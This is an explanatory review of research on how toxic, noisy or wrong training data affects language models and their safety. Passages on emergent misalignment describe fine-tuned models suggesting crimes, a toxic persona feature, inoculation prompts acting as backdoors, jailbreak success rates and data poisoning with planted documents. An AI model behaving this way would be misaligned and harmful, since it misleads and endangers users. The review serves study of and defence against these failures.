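*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to detoxify later. Earlier studies had found that models pretrained without toxic text are worse at recognising it. Others had found that post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product, tends to bypass toxic behaviour without erasing it. Li and colleagues reason that if a model will know something about toxicity anyway, it may be better for that knowledge to be distinct enough to find and suppress.

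Their argument relies on the idea that networks represent concepts, or features, as directions in the space of their internal activations. A network with more features than dimensions has to let some directions overlap, so suppressing one feature also disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

where v_i is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose three features share a plane. If their lines are evenly spaced, 60° apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two lines are 20° apart and the third is at 80° to both, the third has an entanglement of only 0.17 and the other two have 0.94.

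To test how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model on sequences from three artificial sources. The sources produced 12 features, but the model had only four dimensions for them, so at least two features had to overlap by 0.43 or more. When one source supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8. Adding data from that source brought the entanglement of its features down towards that average. By analogy, a model that has seen hardly any toxic text may entangle toxicity with unrelated concepts.

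### Pretraining with 4chan posts

Li and colleagues then pretrained Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web dataset, in every version and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan to make up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5%. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

Including 4chan posts in the training data did little harm to the models' general ability. On MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% when it made up 20% of the data, with the total amount of text unchanged. The models also became better at recognising toxic statements.

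The researchers used Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups, to train a linear classifier, called a probe, to spot toxic statements from the activations of each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text. With 25% 4chan data, the probes' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. However, more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because the detoxification method uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

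That method, steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. While the model writes, it shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction by a weak, medium or strong amount. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They tested the models on Toxigen and on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. An automatic tool, Perspective API, scored the output from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, a measure of lost fluency:

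| Treatment | Toxigen, clean → 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean → 10% 4chan | Loss, clean → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
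| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model with 4chan data was more toxic on both tests. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference.

The steering rows exaggerate the benefit because medium and strong steering reduced the 4chan model's fluency more than the clean model's. Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. On Toxigen, the 4chan model still did clearly better. With weak steering it scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached only 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the two were about level, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. Steering may work better on Toxigen partly because the researchers trained their probes on that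 dataset.

The DPO results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the probes. At almost the same loss, the 4chan model scored less than half as high as the clean model on Real Toxicity Prompts, and it also did better on Toxigen.

Strong steering probably harms next-token prediction too much to be useful. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7.4% at a loss of 2.60, and 4.0% at a loss of 3.23.

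Li and colleagues also searched for strings of text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

### What the 4chan result leaves open

The experiment covers one small model, two training runs per version and one unwanted trait. Li and colleagues chose 10% as the best dose because it gave the lowest toxicity after steering, and they used the same test to report the benefit. Beyond 10%, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, results were about equally good at 10% and 15%. The best dose could be quite different for a larger model or for a trait such as dishonesty.

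The 4chan models also had more training text, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. The MMLU comparison corrected for this, but the toxicity tests apparently did not. The researchers also did not train a model with the same amount of harmless forum posts, which would show whether the benefit came from the toxicity or just from a wider range of informal language.

A 4chan post, unlike a mislabelled photo, gives the model correct information about how toxic people write. The result therefore supports keeping some unwanted text, but not leaving errors in a dataset. Similarly, the mislabelled copies in Abramov's toy experiment helped only because their labels carried information about shapes and colours.

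### Random tokens in text

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained GPT-2-style models on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text was about 0.2% higher with 5% noise than with none, and about 1% higher with 20% noise. Part of this small increase arose because the noisy models trained on fewer clean tokens in the same number of steps.

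Ru and colleagues explain the result by assuming that no opening stretch of text occurs in both the noise and the clean data. If α is the share of noise, the training loss then splits into two parts:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss on clean text + α × loss on noise

A large enough model can lower the two parts almost independently. After a normal sentence it predicts normal words, and after gibberish it spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. A model can't separate the two this way under symmetric label noise, because right and wrong labels are attached to the same kinds of photo.

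The researchers also tested whether the noise affected performance on later tasks. They froze the models and trained a linear classifier on their internal features for four text-classification datasets, including film reviews. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% for a model trained with 5% noise drawn mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary. Yet this model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% evenly spread noise, so loss alone does not fully predict how useful a model will be. The drop in accuracy disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

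Models trained with random noise had a slightly lower loss than the clean model on arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, the only hint of a benefit. Ru and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and say the finding needs further investigation.

Random tokens can also ruin a training run. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5.2 billion parameters and counted how often the loss rose sharply and stayed high. They repeated each setting 20 times, and this never happened in the runs on clean text.

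Their most harmful noise consisted of only five tokens, inserted at random within documents. Real junk often has a small vocabulary too. A hash code such as "4f2a9c1e0d" contains only digits and a few letters. Failures became more common with more noise and especially with more layers. In a model with 35 layers, 5% noise caused three of the 20 runs to fail. The models lacked a normalisation step that other developers use to stabilise training, so models with that step may cope better.

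### Preparing a model for noisy text

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a short stage before pretraining that is meant to make models more tolerant of noise. In this stage, the model learns to predict sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters. The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on those before it, so there are patterns to learn.

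The researchers then pretrained a billion-parameter model on C4, replacing up to 15% of the sequences with random tokens. With 15% noise, the prepared model reached the unprepared model's final loss with 49% less natural text. The preparation used only 65 million tokens.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, 15% noise raised the unprepared model's perplexity from 114 to 160 and the prepared model's from 77 to 94. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Noise harmed both models, and the preparation helped even with clean text. These results are evidence that a model can learn to tolerate noise, but not that noise in the pretraining text is useful.

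Guo and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the models' attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. During noisy pretraining, unprepared models increasingly used corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, as if the noise had a pattern. Prepared models soon did this less. The benefit of preparation depended on the structure of the artificial sequences. In smaller models, preparing with random tokens gave about the same results as no preparation, and sequences that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples barely helped.

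### Wrong captions and labels for image generators

Fixed errors have helped more clearly in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a label or caption. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) pretrained over 50 of these models in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*. They changed some ImageNet labels to random classes for models guided by labels, and swapped captions between pairs of images for models guided by text. They corrupted 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the data.

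The researchers generated 50,000 images with each model and used several measures:

- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.
- The Inception Score is higher when a classifier finds the images recognisable and varied.
- The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption.
- Precision and recall measure how realistic the images are and how much of the variety of real images they cover.

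Corruption of up to 7.5% improved FID, the Inception Score and the CLIP score, and made the images more diverse. At higher rates, almost all the measures eventually got worse, though some remained better than with clean data. Slight corruption also helped when the errors were less random, as when GPT-4 altered the captions. The benefit persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow outlines of objects.

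Chen and colleagues argue that slight corruption keeps a model from reproducing its training images too closely. They prove a version of this for data made up of Gaussian clusters, where adding noise to the numbers that represent a label spreads the generated samples more widely. A small amount of noise also brings the samples closer to the true distribution. The theorem doesn't cover swapped captions.

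These results are some of the best evidence that fixed errors can help. The CLIP score improved along with FID and the Inception Score, and it is the only one of the three that measures whether an image matches its prompt. Image generators may benefit where classifiers usually don't because varied output is desirable in a generator, while a classifier has to give one correct answer.

Even so, a developer has little reason to leave wrong captions in place. Chen and colleagues found that adding fresh noise to the numerical representation of every label or caption during training improved results more than fixed wrong labels did. For one ImageNet model, the noise lowered FID from 9.4 to 6.9 and raised the Inception Score from 138 to 181.

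The effect of pretraining errors can depend on the later task. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which slight label noise in pretraining improved image classifiers on later tasks with familiar kinds of data but made them worse on unfamiliar kinds. Ru and colleagues add that performance on unfamiliar data declined further as the noise increased. A developer who tests only on familiar data would see only the improvement.

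### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering is best justified for facts that could help someone cause serious harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They tested the models' knowledge with exam-style questions that are relevant to such threats but harmless in themselves.

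Their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist. The simplest version drops any document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A second version, for the last phase of training, passes suspicious documents to a small language model that classifies their content. It dropped about 5% of the documents in that phase, compared with 9.4% under the blocklist alone. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

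When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They kept the total amount of training text equal by repeating some of the remaining documents, so a difference in size doesn't complicate the comparison as it does in the 4chan experiment.

The ignorance was also hard to undo. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But filtering didn't stop them from using hazardous information in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen topic, helped with this. No combination of defences withstood further training combined with hazardous information in the prompt.

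O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether false information would strengthen the filter. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and added the altered papers to the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate biology texts familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess answers.

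### Labelling and rewriting toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues suggest how to reconcile their results with those of Li and colleagues. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work the facts out. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so removing toxic examples may leave the model able to produce toxic text but less able to recognise it. This is still a hypothesis, since the two experiments also differ in model size, data and tests.

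Developers can rewrite or mark harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to explain the dangers or the history. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure drops any continuation that the model would be likely to follow with the marker. With these measures combined, attempts to elicit harmful output succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, although the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests.

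*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with training only on safe text. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 600 billion tokens, with the rewritten and marked text introduced at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Straight after pretraining, under ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and those given the rewritten and marked text after 20% or 60% were the safest. With the search procedure, introducing it at the start worked best. Introducing it earlier also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text inside the model, in line with Li and colleagues' probe results.

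The safe-only text also lacked the refusal examples, so this result doesn't prove that safe-only text is harmful. A fairer test would train every model on the same refusals and vary only the descriptions of harmful topics.

Toxicity labels alone have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that label each training text at the start with how toxic it is, then prompt the model for non-toxic text. The methods reduced the Toxigen score from 41.4 with clean data to 22.0 and 19.0, but reduced the Real Toxicity Prompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

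In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small language models, deleting toxic training sentences worked better than rewriting them. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful. Deleting these significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly reduced their performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance equally but bias less, so the toxic content itself had contributed to the bias. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because that model introduced its own biases.

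### Choosing what to keep

The choice depends first on whether the text contains anything worth learning. Gibberish doesn't, and it wastes training time and can destabilise a large model, so the only reason to leave it in is the effort of finding it. Hazardous facts are dangerous for a model to learn, and deletion is the only one of these methods shown to keep such facts out of a model through long retraining. Deletion works best when only a few documents contain the facts and a filter can recognise those documents.

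Whether to remove toxic text from pretraining data depends on what happens after pretraining. A developer who will release the model without further training has good reason to remove toxic text, because before post-training, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean data. If post-training will follow, some toxic text may help, and labelling or rewriting the text can teach a model about the subject with less direct imitation. Developers can test this by varying the amount of toxic text and comparing the finished models, since a comparison straight after pretraining would have favoured the clean data.

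A low overall share of bad text does not prove that a dataset is safe, because an attacker may need only a few planted documents to implant a specific behaviour. Experiments with random tokens are a poor guide to this risk because planted documents, unlike random tokens, can all teach the same pattern.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every response. But if it publishes the parameters, users can run the model without steering, and any toxicity left from pretraining returns.

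## Fine-tuning experiments on wrong answers

Developers often fine-tune a language model on only a few thousand examples, and errors in these examples have had very different effects. In some experiments, models trained on worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer still learned to reason. In others, a model trained on a few thousand examples of bad advice about one subject suggested crimes in reply to unrelated questions.

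### Worked solutions with wrong answers

A common way to teach a small model mathematics is to have a larger model write solutions and keep only those with the right final answer. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested whether the rejected solutions are also useful for training. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. For each problem with both right and wrong answers, they picked one solution of each kind. They then fine-tuned the smaller Gemma-2-2B on the right solutions, on the wrong ones, or on the correct, human-written solutions included in MATH.

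Over five runs, the small model averaged 16.2% on test problems after training on correct human solutions, 18.3% after training on wrong solutions, and 22.3% after training on correct solutions from the same source as the wrong ones. The human solutions were a weak baseline, since the small model scored 17% with no fine-tuning and four worked examples in its prompt.

Results on other tasks varied. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the same model reached 29% with human solutions, 40% with wrong ones and 38% with right ones. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target, it reached 16% with wrong solutions and 36% with right ones.

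Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger comparison. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each set. These are average scores on five mathematics tests, using the standard cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
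|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

When runs with a second loss function are included, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on right ones did. The models had not simply memorised the errors. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on those same problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right solutions.

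Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learn how to approach problems, such as by breaking them down and working through them step by step. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on solutions to 444 problems it could already solve improved it about as much as training it on 3,000 random problems.

### Other explanations for the benefit

Wrong solutions might look useful only because there are more of them. Yu and colleagues' wrong set was 16% larger than the right one, which is unlikely to matter much. The difference in size is a more serious problem in their test of mixed data. Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.4% after fine-tuning on only 512 right solutions, and 26.4% when the researchers added five wrong solutions for each right one. But this made the set six times as large, and they did not test an equally large set of only right solutions.

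Dataset size also confounds an experiment in *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which teaches reasoning models to write shorter solutions. Training on all 1,000 collected solutions gave 50.0% on the AIME25 competition problems, while training on only the 421 correct ones gave 43.3%. On HMMT25, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. Each test has 30 problems, so the AIME25 gap is two problems. Replacing the tags that mark off parts of a solution with random words, which should matter little, moved the two scores by about 7 and 10 points. Both versions also lowered the model's AIME25 score, which was 73.3% before this training. A fairer test would compare the 421 correct solutions with 421 drawn at random from all 1,000.

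Difficulty is another possible confound, because hard problems get more wrong answers. Fan and colleagues found that keeping only right answers removed many long solutions to hard problems. This may explain some of their result, but it probably matters less in Yu and colleagues' experiments, where 500 problems with many solutions each worked as well as 16,000 with a few each.

One of the two explanations Chandra and colleagues favour is that model-written solutions are easier for the small model to learn from because they are closer to what it would write. When Gemma-2-27B paraphrased the human solutions, the small model's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 30% to 37%. Style may not be the whole reason, because in the example they print, the paraphrase also ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt specifies, and the human solution doesn't.

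The other explanation is that most steps in a wrong solution are sound. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions in which every step used invented formulas, and mixed these with its right solutions. A lower starting loss means that the text is closer to the small model's own style:

| Training solutions | Starting loss | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
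| Model-written, right answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

All the model-written sets start at about the same loss, but accuracy falls from 23% to 8% as the sound reasoning in them disappears. The wrong solutions must therefore have contained something worth learning beyond a familiar style.

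Chandra and colleagues also read ten solutions with wrong answers themselves, six of which had only minor faults, and ten with right answers, four of which had faulty reasoning. One problem was to count the four-course programmes a student can choose under certain rules. One solution got the right answer, 9, but counted the same three programmes three times. Another divided the problem into the correct cases but miscounted two of them and got the wrong answer, 15. A filter based on final answers would keep the first solution and discard the second, which is the better training example.

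Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Many of their wrong solutions are nearly correct, so the result shows that fine-tuning can tolerate local errors but provides little evidence about reasoning that is entirely wrong.

### Useful solutions and valid ones

Natural-language solutions are hard to check step by step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. It records which quantities each answer depends on, so a program can check every step. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

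When a model trained only on valid solutions got the right answer, its solution was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. More than half of those invalid solutions had no arithmetic or formal errors. Instead, a step used the wrong quantity, which could be detected only by comparing the solution with the problem.

Other models trained on damaged solutions. Some had their opening sentences scrambled into a jumble of the same tokens, and others came from a different problem altogether:

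| Training solutions | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The models trained on scrambled solutions never wrote a valid solution, but light scrambling did not reduce their accuracy. A solution can therefore be useful without being valid. It still has to be about the same problem, since solutions from other problems worked worse than no solutions at all. The models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentages would not carry over to a commercial system.

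### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can change more than a model's accuracy. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on requests for code paired with responses that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code but also became toxic and harmful on general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the code was secure, or when the request gave an educational reason for insecure code.

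*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, extended the finding to other kinds of bad data. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of incorrect answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

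To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features. One feature that became more active after the fine-tuning normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

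One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. If thousands of fine-tuning examples contain harmful advice, making such a character more active lowers the loss on all of them. But the character also has views on money, power and crime, so the model's answers change on those subjects too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) mentions a harmless parallel in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they lived in it.

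*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. Steering a model along a persona direction made 45% of its answers misaligned, while 98% remained coherent. Steering it equally far in a random direction made none misaligned. However, a score for predicting how much broad misalignment each dataset would cause did not work. It ranked the two most harmful datasets no higher than the harmless educational one.

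### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. These shares are not safe limits, because the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% incorrect examples, when tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

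A second estimate is higher but less reliable. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health and legal data in which 10% to 90% of the examples were wrong. Their graphs show noticeable moral effects only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none for code. But the results section calls the effect of 10–25% wrong data insignificant, while the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10%.

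*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment carried over easily from one subject to another if the task stayed the same, but much less from one task to another. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad tutoring tended to misbehave as a tutor in other subjects.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing ordinary chat data into bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similarly short round of fine-tuning on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Some misbehaviour remained on a broader set of tests.

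### Accounting for the bad examples

If misalignment depends on what the examples imply about the assistant, a developer could change that implication without changing the examples. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You give dangerous medical advice." The bad response then shows an assistant following instructions, so training on it should be less likely to make the model malicious in general. The developer removes the instruction after training.

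*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on insecure code. Instructions that described bad behaviour, whether in general terms or by mentioning insecure code, prevented much of the misalignment. An irrelevant phrase did not, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning. Betley and colleagues' educational control fits this result, because there too the request gave a reason for the insecure code.

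The method has side effects. A model that has learned to misbehave under one instruction may do so again when a user writes something similar, which amounts to a backdoor. The instruction can also suppress traits that the developer wanted the examples to teach. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or an explicit order to reject the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative meant to create fewer backdoors. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a broader comparison of methods that act during training, none of which fully confined the bad behaviour to its original subject.

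### Scattered slips and consistent faults

The share of wrong answers cannot explain why training on bad advice causes misalignment and training on wrong solutions does not, because every answer in both kinds of dataset was wrong. The subject matter cannot explain it either, because Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with mathematics answers.

One difference is consistency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random. In another, every problem of a given type had the same false rule applied to it. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

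share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

where the sum runs over all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the false rule. These models therefore showed some preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none over consistent ones. Smaller models showed no preference in either case. One exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a solution, against which the correct solution's share was 55.6%.

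Even a model with no bias toward the truth can benefit when errors are scattered. Suppose it assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and divides the other 50% evenly among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong solution then gets about 4%, so the correct one is the most likely. If all the errors follow one rule, a single wrong solution gets the whole 50% and ties with the correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found the same threshold for image labels.

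Krestnikov's models had no prior knowledge, whereas a model being fine-tuned has already seen a lot of correct mathematics. It should therefore resist isolated errors better. But it has also learned malicious characters, which fine-tuning on bad advice can bring out.

The errors also differ in what they suggest about their source. A miscount in an otherwise careful solution looks like an honest mistake. A model cannot predict it from the problem, and learning it does not help on the next example. Six thousand harmful answers have an obvious common explanation, which is that the adviser is careless or means harm, and that explanation applies far beyond the original subject. A consistent false rule in arithmetic is an intermediate case, because the model can learn it but it applies only to arithmetic.

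This reconciliation fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly. Chandra and Yu and their colleagues measured accuracy in small open models, while Wang and colleagues mainly measured misalignment in GPT-4o. A direct test would fine-tune one model on solutions with honest mistakes and another on deliberately wrong solutions to the same problems, then measure accuracy and misalignment in both.

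### Checking alignment data

Two fine-tuning sets of 6,000 answers could each contain 300 errors, with assorted miscounts in one and subtly harmful health advice in the other. Checking each item would give both sets the same score of 95% correct. The miscounts would probably do little harm, but the harmful health advice makes up 5% of its set, the share at which Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active.

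Checking items one by one can also miss faults, because insecure code may run and pass its tests, and a solution with a right answer may rest on invalid steps. Developers therefore need to sort the errors by type and source and check whether one description fits many of them. A description such as "gives users dangerous advice" is worrying even if it fits only a few per cent of the data, though less so if the users' requests explain the behaviour.

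Developers should test the finished model on subjects beyond those in its training data, because misalignment spreads more easily across subjects than across tasks. For example, they should test a model fine-tuned to give medical advice on giving financial and legal advice, as well as on open-ended questions. The model's internal features may show misalignment before its answers do. Wang and colleagues recommend giving priority to data used near the end of training.

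Solutions with honest mistakes are worth keeping when correct ones are scarce, especially for hard problems where filtering out wrong answers would leave almost no solutions. These experiments give little reason to add wrong solutions when a developer has enough correct ones from the same source.

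## Reward models trained on noisy preferences

After fine-tuning a language model on example responses, developers usually train it on preferences too. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and judges which is better. A preference flip occurs when the annotator picks the worse one. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain sound steps, but a comparison records only which response is better, and a flip reverses that. Flips therefore seem less likely to help than most other errors.

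### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Most developers link rewards to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The margin, m, is the difference between the two rewards. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a margin of 2.2 means 90%, and a margin of 4.6 means 99%. Training minimises −log σ(m), the cross-entropy loss for two classes, where m is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high rewards and penalises it for moving too far from the starting model.

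Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses a known formula for the model that best balances reward against the penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing response y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

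r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

m = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

DPO trains the language model directly, using this margin in the same loss, −log σ(m), so flipped preference labels cause the same basic problem with or without a reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, calls DPO a breakthrough in accessibility, although people did not find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023.

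### How often annotators disagree

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that their annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40% for both human and AI annotators, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones.

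The rate at which annotators disagree can overstate or understate the rate at which their labels are flipped. If two annotators share the same view and each one's label flips independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 27% then implies a flip rate of only about 16%, and one of 37% implies about 24%. Disagreement understates the flip rate when annotators make the same mistake. If they all prefer the same long but wrong answer, they agree perfectly and the flip rate on that pair is 100%.

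Disagreements and errors have three main sources. The first is carelessness and confusion. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort feedback.

Another source is bias, such as a preference for long or neatly formatted answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, measured how strongly an ordinary reward model had learned this bias, using comparisons in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length was 0.49, and the model picked the better response only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

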